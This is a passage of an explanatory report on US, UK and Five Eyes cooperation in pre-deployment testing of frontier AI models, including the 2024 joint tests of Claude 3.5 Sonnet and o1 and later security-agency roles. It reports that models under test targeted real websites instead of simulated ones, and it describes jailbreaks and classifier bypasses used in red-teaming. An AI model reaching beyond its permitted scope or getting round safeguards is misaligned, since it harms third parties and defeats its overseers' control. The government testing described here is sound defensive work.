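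The British statement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, says the two countries will improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". That phrase goes beyond anything in the earlier agreements. The statement also says the partnership builds on the two countries' national security ties.

That phrase is the strongest evidence in these documents that intelligence ties matter to AI testing. It connects a partnership between two civilian institutes to the alliance, and Britain couldn't offer the same channels to a non-member. For example, if Canadian intelligence learned how a criminal group was using a new model, these channels would be a natural way to tell the British.

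Still, the phrase does not commit the governments to joint classified testing. "Sensitive reporting" most naturally means reports about threats or incidents, which would give testers the threat knowledge they need but not necessarily any test questions. The statement covers coordinated evaluations separately, as part of technical cooperation, and the governments have agreed only to explore them. The reference to Five Eyes channels also came more than two years after the partnership began, so it is weak evidence of why the two countries started working together.

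### What all five governments have said together

New Zealand's cyber security centre joined the other Five Eyes cyber security agencies in issuing a three-page public warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Six officials signed it on 22 June, including two Americans, one from the NSA and one from the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The signatories expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations within months, and told business leaders to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse their response to an attack.

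Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) noted that the statement gave few details and mostly restated standard security advice. The statement doesn't commit the governments to anything on AI testing. The officials say that the way they share information on cyber threats is critical to their collective security, but they don't promise to share more or mention classified work on models. They also don't explain their forecast of "months", which may rest on secret evidence.

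Two months later the five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney for their annual Five Country Ministerial, which has the same members as the intelligence alliance but deals with matters such as borders, policing and terrorism. The communiqué from 25–26 August, which the Australian Department of Home Affairs published as *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has a section on AI and national security. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists AI and national security as one of five priorities for the year.

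In that section, the ministers commit to working more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models". The commitment came two months after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend some foreign access to its Mythos models, so the subject was probably sensitive. The communiqué doesn't specify who should get access or how soon. Its stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cyber security, which fit defensive access better than testing before release. It also doesn't include a statement that Washington will allow American companies to give the other four governments access.

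The ministers also discussed which characteristics of an AI model might call for more government scrutiny. An agreed list would let the five governments decide together which models to test, but the communiqué records only a discussion and doesn't name any characteristics. They also compared lessons from their national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency.

The communiqué is a political commitment that creates no legal duties, and it does not mention classified testing. New Zealand, which appears to have no testing institute, still gains from it because it is the only one of these documents that gives the country any stake in access to frontier models.

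### Similar agreements with countries outside the alliance

The United States has signed similar agreements with countries outside the Five Eyes, which suggests that membership does not explain these agreements. It signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025, a month after the British one. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents both as building on the deal with Britain. Each includes a partnership between CAISI and the other country's AI safety institute.

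The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) is close to the British text. Both provide for the institutes to work on measurement and standards and to improve their understanding of advanced models. Two differences favour Britain. The British clause refers to the capabilities of the "most advanced" models, while the Japanese one covers advanced models alongside uses in particular industries, with the aim of wider adoption. The British clause also includes staff exchanges, which the Japanese one omits.

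These differences bring the British clause somewhat closer to frontier testing. The reason could be intelligence ties, though neither text mentions classified work, or it could be UK AISI's greater experience with frontier models.

Japan got the better terms on timing, because its deal took effect as soon as both sides had signed, on 28 October 2025, and did not depend on progress in trade talks. South Korea's deal is also non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) reported that South Korea and the United States agreed to set up a working group to implement it in February 2026, the same month the British talks were tentatively restarting.

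The American government wanted more agreements of this kind. The American Institute of Physics quotes Kratsios as saying in Japan that the United States rejects "global governance of AI innovation" and prefers bilateral deals. He also called Japan a trusted technology partner. British ministers speak of Australia in similar terms.

Britain has also sought partners outside the alliance. It announced AI safety partnerships with France and Singapore in 2024. On 12 November 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Norway to explore joint testing of AI and secure hosting for public-sector computing, according to *Norway and Britain's AI Pact* (Teige, 2026). Britain's promise to Canada a month earlier was likewise only to explore coordinated evaluations.

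| Document | Legal force | What it says on AI models | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | Statement of intentions | Shared methods and at least one joint test on a public model | Not in the published summary |
| UK–Canada partnership, May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Political commitment | Shared computing, later also exploring coordinated evaluations | "Sensitive reporting" through Five Eyes channels |
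| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Expressly non-binding | Standards, advanced capabilities and staff exchanges | Not mentioned |
| US–Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Expressly non-binding | Standards, advanced models and industry uses | Not mentioned |
| UK–Australia memorandum, May 2026 | Statement of aims | Testing practice and joint research | Not in the published accounts |
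| Five Eyes cyber agencies' statement, June 2026 | Advice to business | No commitment on testing | Not mentioned |
| Five Country Ministerial communiqué, August 2026 | Political commitment | Work with industry on timely access | Not mentioned |
| UK–Norway statement, November 2026 | Statement of intent | Exploring joint testing | None reported |

The agreements use similar wording for members and outsiders, which suggests that a government doesn't have to belong to the Five Eyes to get an agreement on AI testing. But Japan, South Korea, France and Norway, which are outside the Five Eyes, are all American allies, so a government may still need the trust of the American or British government.

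It is also hard to tell from agreements this general what the institutes do under them. The same commitment to share best practice could mean one meeting a year with Tokyo and daily contact with London. In 2024 the American and British institutes promised a single test on a public model, and within months they were testing unreleased models together.

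## The joint US-UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before either model was released. The institutes published a detailed technical report on each test. These reports show where most parts of the tests came from and some of what the two governments shared.

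The scores are out of date. In the American tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges. Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first model to complete every task in that set, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. UK AISI has also moved to harder tests. In 2024 only two of its cyber tasks needed expert skills. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level tasks in a newer British suite, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

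The old and new British scores are not directly comparable because the tests have changed. A 2026 comparison by UK AISI used 70 cyber tasks with five attempts at each, whereas the 2024 tests used 47 tasks with ten attempts.

### From sharing results to testing together

The institutes shared results before they ran a joint test. In June 2024, less than three months after the two governments signed their memorandum, Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that UK AISI had tested the model before launch and that US AISI had received the results, according to Anthropic.

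UK AISI may not have had very deep access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic would probably have mentioned deeper access if it had given any, and noted that Anthropic described its techniques for stopping the model from refusing requests as internal. This is weak evidence, since it relies on what Anthropic left out. But if the first institute's access was shallow, a second government may gain little from receiving its results, because it will have the same gaps in its knowledge and cannot run further tests to fill them.

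For the upgraded Sonnet in October, both institutes had access to the model and ran their own tests.

### How the institutes ran the tests

The institutes tested each model for a limited period before its release and gave the developer their initial findings before then. Anthropic released Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety document for the model, confirms that both institutes evaluated a version of o1 before release.

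The US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the work as parallel testing. The institutes worked together to improve their methods and interpret the findings. The tests of both models covered cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development. The Sonnet tests also covered safeguards, meaning how well the model refuses harmful requests.

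For many tasks, the testers set the model up as an agent, which means they let it use software tools to work towards a goal over many steps. US AISI and UK AISI describe the procedure in their Sonnet report:

1. The testing software sends the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything the agent has done so far.
2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning followed by a proposed action.
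3. The software turns the proposal into a command and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.
4. The software adds the result to the record and sends it back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches its limit.

Staff first ran these agents on practice tasks and read the logs for faults that might make the model look weaker than it was. They fixed the prompts and tools, then ran the full tests. The early version of o1 needed more of this work because it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but a version of o1 that used tools better might have scored higher.

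The institutes also ran the tests on reference models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with the original Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. These comparisons help show whether a release would add anything new. A model that can break into a weakly protected website adds less risk if anyone can already use another model to do so.

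The comparisons were not entirely even because the testers had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, partly to avoid missing a dangerous improvement in the new one. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would cost, so a user with a bigger budget could probably get more out of either model.

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or ready to launch.

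### The cyber results

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that researchers at Stanford University had collected from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into or decode something to find a "flag", usually a hidden string of characters. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score, Pass@10, is the share of challenges that the model solved at least once.

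The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges (13), compared with 35% (14) for the best reference model. o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for its best reference model.

UK AISI used 47 challenges of the same general type. It took 15 from a public competition. Its staff and outside specialists in offensive hacking wrote the other 32, which it kept private. Private tasks can reflect particular kinds of misuse. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private challenges than on the public ones, which might mean it had seen some public answers during training, but the samples were too small to tell.

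Expert reviewers rated the difficulty of each British task. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice tasks. The best reference model solved 82% and 29%.

The o1 report gives two scores for the apprentice tasks. The summary of its cyber findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) puts o1 at 46%, the same as the upgraded Sonnet. The detailed results put o1 at 36% and Sonnet at 46%, and US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36% for o1. But o1 could not have scored 36% on the 13 apprentice tasks, because no whole number of tasks gives that percentage. It did score 36% on a subset of them that tested finding vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied the wrong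 number. Even at 36%, o1 would have been about one task behind Sonnet.

UK AISI also studied how much human help Sonnet needed when it failed. In one private task with three security flaws, the model consistently found two. It made no progress exploiting the third, a flaw in the encryption, even after the tester gave it hints. In another task, it failed to write a working attack even when the tester supplied the right strategy and an outline of the code. These trials suggest Sonnet's failures on those tasks were not just bad luck.

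### The biology, software and safeguard results

The published biology results come only from US AISI. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, to compare the models with PhD-level experts. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than the experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use software tools.

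o1 matched the experts on tables and came close on sequences with the same kind of help. It also reached their level on cloning when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. Multiple-choice questions may have flattered the models, however. When US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce their own answers, scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a piece of DNA.

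The biology questions tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI said it was uncertain how o1's biological abilities translated into real-world risks, and suggested studies in which people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

To test software and AI development, US AISI asked the models to improve simple machine-learning programs, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting program, and 100% meant matching the best human result. UK AISI tested software engineering and general reasoning with its own set of tasks.

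| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model for Sonnet | o1 | Best reference model for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
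| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Sonnet's safeguards did badly against both institutes' jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. One British jailbreak got the model to comply with 78% of a set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 98% within five tries. The US institute also found that jailbreaks worked on most harmful requests. Both institutes noted that other public models had similar weaknesses. UK AISI has continued to work with Anthropic and OpenAI on strengthening their safeguards, as it described in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

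### How much the scores can tell us

o1's lead on the American cyber challenges looks like the clearest sign of progress in either test. The formula in the o1 report gives a sense of how firm it is.

o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, and the best reference model solved 14. Count each solved challenge as 1 and each failure as 0, so that the average is the share solved, *p*. The standard deviation of these scores is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically vary from one set of similar challenges to another, is the standard deviation divided by √(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of challenges.

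- For o1: √(0.45 × 0.55) ÷ √39 = 0.497 ÷ 6.245 ≈ 0.080, or 8.0 percentage points.
- For the best reference model: √(0.35 × 0.65) ÷ √39 = 0.477 ÷ 6.245 ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 points.

Both match the errors that the institutes published. The Sonnet report divides by √*N* instead, which changes the result by only about 0.1 points.

The ranges within one standard error of each score overlap, at 37% to 53% for o1 and about 27% to 43% for the reference model. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the 10-point gap would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the gap. The two scores alone therefore aren't enough to establish that o1 would do better on a new set of challenges.

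Both models attempted the same 40 challenges, though, so their errors are not really independent. According to the technical report, o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, so it differed from the best reference model on only four challenges and solved all four. If the models were equally good, each of those four would be like a coin toss, and o1 would come out ahead on all of them one time in 16. That makes the result somewhat stronger than the overlapping ranges suggest, but four challenges are few. The three that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, so its improvement may have been narrow.

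The British apprentice scores are even less certain. Sonnet solved five of 14 tasks (36%), against four (29%) for the comparison, and its score has a standard error of about 13 points.

The standard errors also leave out some sources of uncertainty, such as how a score might change with a different agent. When the institutes reran the upgraded Sonnet as a reference model for o1, several of its scores changed. Its British apprentice score rose from 36% to 46%, on 13 tasks instead of 14. Its American machine-learning score fell from 57% to 49% after US AISI changed the number of attempts and the limits on each. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between models.

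### Why the two institutes' scores cannot be pooled

Combining the American and British cyber results would not simply give a larger sample, because the two sets of challenges measure different things. US AISI reported one score for challenges that took human teams from two minutes to almost 25 hours to solve. UK AISI reported separate scores by difficulty, which its reviewers judged. It also gave the models very little information in each prompt, and in the Sonnet test it corrected some results by hand when the agent had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format.

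The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American challenges and about 26 of the 29 British non-expert tasks. Pooling the results would give a success rate of 57%, which is far from the rate on either set. If UK AISI had written ten more easy tasks, the pooled score would probably have been higher without any change in the model.

o1 came out ahead on the US institute's cyber challenges, but on the UK institute's non-expert tasks it trailed the upgraded Sonnet, 79% to 90%. Anyone who saw only the American results might have thought that o1 was a general advance in hacking ability. Together, the two sets of results support the more cautious conclusion that o1 performed roughly like existing models, with a possible improvement in cryptography. Two governments can check each other in this way without sharing any test questions.

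### Where security agencies appear

Security agencies had a documented role in the o1 test. Cyber specialists from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and US AISI read transcripts of the models' attempts at the American challenges. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and limits might mean for real attacks. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security also helped US AISI with biology.

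The cyber review is an example of an intelligence agency adding threat knowledge to an AI test. But the challenges were public, and the NSA specialists reviewed them only after the models had attempted them. Nothing in the o1 report suggests that the specialists wrote secret tasks. The institutes did not publish the specialists' opinions or say whether UK AISI saw them. They list the review as part of the American method and do not mention GCHQ.

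The Sonnet report does not describe a review of this kind, so the two institutes seem to have started joint testing without the NSA's help, or at least without acknowledging any.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, helped UK AISI write a private set of 115 requests for help with crimes. It suggested new requests and better wording for existing ones. UK AISI used part of this set, including requests about fraud and illegal sales, to test Sonnet's safeguards. An interior ministry in almost any country could offer this kind of government expertise.

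UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time". It may have been protecting classified information or complying with a contract with the developer. It may also have been concerned that a detailed account of what a model can do in biology might help someone misuse it, even if every question came from a textbook. US AISI had less to protect because its questions were already public. The reports do not make clear whether the Americans saw the unpublished British findings.

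### What the institutes shared

Both institutes used Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing AI models. UK AISI had released it as open source before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to the institute's *Our fourth progress report*. Inspect handles routine parts of a test, such as giving a model prompts and tools and using another model to grade its answers. US AISI adapted both its cyber challenges and its machine-learning tasks to run on Inspect.

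Using the same software makes it easier for two institutes to compare methods or repeat each other's work, but it doesn't require any special trust, because anyone can download Inspect. For cyber tasks, the institutes gave their agents Ghidra, a program for analysing other software. Ghidra comes from the NSA, but anyone can download it too.

The safeguard tests provide better evidence of trust. US AISI attacked the upgraded Sonnet with jailbreaks from the internet, from its own staff and from UK AISI. UK AISI shared an unpublished jailbreak that it had developed for the original Sonnet, and it worked on the upgraded model. The UKUSA agreement let its parties withhold this kind of know-how more easily than finished intelligence.

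The jailbreak was private, but there is no sign that it was classified. UK AISI based it on a publicly known technique, and both institutes used it on a commercial model. The institutes probably had to trust each other to keep it confidential, but that takes much less trust than sharing a state secret with a foreign government.

Some of the other restricted material came from outside government. UK AISI adapted just over half of its groups of software and reasoning tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, including some from METR's private collection. Anthropic supplied a version of the upgraded Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests. This version was not public, and no intelligence agency could have provided it. US AISI used it to grade the answers that its jailbreaks produced.

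| Part of the tests | Main source | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| American cyber, biology and machine-learning tasks | Published benchmarks | Yes |
| British cyber tasks | A public competition, UK AISI and outside specialists | 15 of 47 |
| British software and reasoning tasks | METR and other test developers | Partly |
| Inspect testing software | UK AISI | Yes |
| Ghidra program analysis | NSA | Yes |
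| Jailbreak that both institutes used | UK AISI | No, though the technique was public |
| Sonnet version without refusals | Anthropic | No |
| Expert opinions on the o1 transcripts | NSA, CISA and US AISI | No |

### Could secret sharing have happened anyway?

The reports document parallel tests, common methods and at least one exchange of unpublished material. They do not show that either government gave the other anything classified.

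Someone who thinks intelligence ties were essential could reply that classified sharing would never appear in a public report. The institutes could have discussed secret findings over a separate channel or written a classified annex. UK AISI did not name the outside hacking specialists who helped write its private tasks, and some may have had intelligence backgrounds. UK AISI's missing biology results would also fit with classified sharing.

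This objection is reasonable, and nothing in the reports rules it out, but the published work did not need any secret exchange. UK AISI rates cyber tasks on a scale that runs up to the skills of a well-resourced state, and none of its tasks in either test reached the two levels that represent state attackers. UK AISI also left out tests of specialist knowledge about critical national infrastructure. GCHQ and the NSA would have the most to add in these two areas. UK AISI explained that automated tests at state level are hard to build because states use such sophisticated methods and so many resources. Secret expertise would presumably help to solve this practical problem.

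US AISI named the NSA, which also weakens the objection a little. The institute evidently did not consider an intelligence agency's involvement too sensitive to mention, so it could have acknowledged British help in equally general terms, though GCHQ might have asked it not to.

For an institute outside the Five Eyes, the main obstacle to running most of these tests in 2024 would have been getting permission from Anthropic and OpenAI. It could have downloaded Inspect and the American tasks, and written its own private tasks. It would have needed UK AISI to share the British jailbreak and the US government to share the NSA's opinions. The reports do not show whether either institute would have refused a request to share them from an ally like Japan.

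## What intelligence and security agencies contribute to AI tests

In the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, NSA specialists read transcripts after the model had finished its tasks. Since then, American security agencies have supplied nuclear weapons experts and a top secret computing environment, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered them to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. British agencies have lent people to UK AISI and advised it, but published accounts give few details of what they did in any particular test. Almost all the documented help went to an agency's own national institute or to an American company, and there is very little evidence that any of it reached an ally.

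### The TRAINS taskforce

American agencies mostly join AI tests through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). US AISI set it up in November 2024 and still chairs it under its later name, CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's AI office;
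- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, which brought in CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. They cover nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. Each member lends experts, technical facilities and other resources. The members also work together to design tests and carry out red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail or misbehave.

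Developers give CAISI their models, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may then take part, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, but NIST does not say how many of the evaluations took place in one, so the total does not show how often secret material mattered.

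All the members of TRAINS are American. Slides from March 2026 list one of TRAINS's goals as passing findings to the US national security community for use in that community's own missions (NIST, 2026). The agencies get these findings in return for their help, and the findings may be harder to share abroad than CAISI's own.

The same slides list UK AISI as a CAISI partner under a memorandum of understanding, in a group with the frontier developers and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government. The group's benefits include early access to models and confidential sharing of evaluation results. NIST doesn't say which of these apply to UK AISI, though sharing results is the most likely.

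UK AISI is the only foreign body on this list. Canada's institute, by then 16 months old, is not on it, even though Canada also belongs to the Five Eyes. This suggests that UK AISI owes its place more to its testing experience, or to Britain's own relationship with Washington, than to Five Eyes membership.

### Nuclear tests in a top secret environment

The best-documented use of classified expertise in an AI test comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would help someone develop a nuclear weapon, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret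 environment.

The civilian testers had a formal link to this expertise through a 2024 memorandum between the Departments of Energy and Commerce, which covers Energy's NNSA and Commerce's NIST (Department of Energy, 2024). In it, the Department of Energy cites its 17 national laboratories and its ability to test AI for national security threats.

In the top secret environment, NNSA's experts could ask about weapon design without exposing secrets in a company's ordinary logs. They could also judge the answers. Someone without access to weapon design data may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and the difference matters for safety.

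Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it did not run its own tests of the model for nuclear risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shared only high-level metrics and guidance with the company to protect sensitive information, so Anthropic knew less about this part of the test than the government did.

After about a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began to develop safeguards together. NNSA listed signs that a conversation about nuclear matters might be dangerous, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones such as homework on nuclear power. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate. Anthropic tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether it had classified them correctly.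 If the 96% refers to those prompts, the classifier got about a dozen wrong. Real users' prompts may be less predictable than artificial ones, so its accuracy in use could be lower.

The classifier has to work on a commercial service, so NNSA presumably kept secret details out of the list. If so, a company could make use of classified knowledge without anyone outside the government seeing the secrets. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. Anyone in Australia or Japan who uses a protected model gets some benefit, whatever their government's intelligence ties.

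None of these accounts mentions a British role, although Britain is the only ally eligible to receive American nuclear weapon design information. If joint US-UK testing normally used secret nuclear knowledge, the work these accounts describe would have been an obvious place to use it.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023. The center's published work is mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, which is different from finding out what a model can do. In April 2024, for example, the center and the cyber security agencies of all four partner countries issued advice on deploying AI systems securely. The alliance clearly works together on AI security, but agencies can write such advice without testing an unreleased model.

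The NSA's centre now appears to be called the "Super Intelligence Security Center". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* uses that name and explains that a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI likewise seems to have become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

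On 16 October 2026 the two centres and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. They concern agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, such as breaking into an outside system. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance advises testers to limit what an agent can reach, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and expect it to find their configuration mistakes. An NSA centre has a lot to offer on containing hostile software, and the civilian institute, CAISSI, also contributed expertise from running secure tests of frontier models.

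### Testing under the June 2026 order

The order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA a much more direct role in AI evaluations. Defense One (2026) reported that in May the administration was still debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee them. The NSA was already testing Mythos by then.

The White House put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the new arrangements and told them to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. They work as follows:

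1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about this while the model is still in development.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
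4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order also requires the government to protect developers' confidential information, and states that this part of it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

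Developers give access voluntarily, but as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. The NSA would still need to use the model, but it could do so as a customer. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and suitable technical staff, so the cleared people and approved buildings that classified testing needs do not have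 to belong to an intelligence agency.

It is unclear how much of this is operating. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," but he did not name any companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model (Defense One, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House had already told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

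The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). One question this leaves open, according to Conner, is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some of CAISI's own work may have become less visible at the same time. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible and to have it work with the NSA. The October guidance shows that the two bodies still work together and CAISI can publish advice, but it contains no test results.

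In 2024, any government could download the American cyber challenges and repeat the test. The new benchmark is classified, so allies cannot do the same with it, and intelligence ties may matter more for American cyber tests after June 2026 than they did when joint testing began. There is no public sign yet that Britain or any other ally has received the benchmark.

### UK AISI, GCHQ and the defence laboratory

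The clearest link between UK AISI and British intelligence is the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the institute. He presumably knows what GCHQ can offer and whom to ask for it. But most of the other leaders the institute lists came from elsewhere. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI, while its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute also has more than 100 technical staff, so it is hard to attribute its testing skill to GCHQ.

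ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so this was a public commitment to use an intelligence agency's knowledge. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* also names the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) as a partner. Dstl runs Britain's chemical and biological defence research at Porton Down and would be the natural place to ask whether a model's advice on a toxic agent was realistic, though neither article describes Dstl making such an assessment.

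GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and UK AISI are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with £8.22 million. Sims lists universities, the Foreign Office and the Alan Turing Institute among the other partners. The laboratory's purpose is to research ways to improve Britain's cyber resilience, and its stated role does not include testing companies' models before release. It does give intelligence officials and UK AISI's researchers a reason to work together regularly.

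In one documented exchange, UK AISI reported a testing incident to the NCSC. It had given models unrestricted internet access in 2026, and in 10 of 122 cases they targeted real websites instead of simulated ones. No real-world harm resulted, according to Eastern Eye. The institute suspended further testing of Mythos, tightened its controls and accepted that it should not have allowed such access without closer supervision. By October it had resumed evaluating frontier models. Intelligence agencies have long handled dangerous software on isolated networks, so they could probably help most with setting up such tests.

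These British links show that UK AISI could get classified help, but not how often it does or whether it may use American material that GCHQ holds. A partnership with the NCSC could involve anything from a secret set of test tasks to comments on a draft.

### American and British tests since 2025

CAISI and UK AISI continued to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems after 2024, with more attention to safeguards. Both companies described the work in September 2025.

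CAISI's engineers tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, an attacker who combined the flaws with a way of misleading the agent could have taken control of its session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

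UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards and a version of the model that did not refuse harmful requests. The institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including before release, and found several ways to bypass them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses, but one was general enough that the company redesigned part of its safeguard system.

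These tests led to clear improvements, made possible by deep access and engineering skill. Anthropic said that governments have particular expertise in areas such as cyber security and threat modelling, but neither company credited the NSA or GCHQ with a specific finding. A good security company might have found flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent if OpenAI had given it access. Judging whether an answer about biology is dangerous may need more specialised knowledge, and UK AISI could have received some of that from Dstl without saying so.

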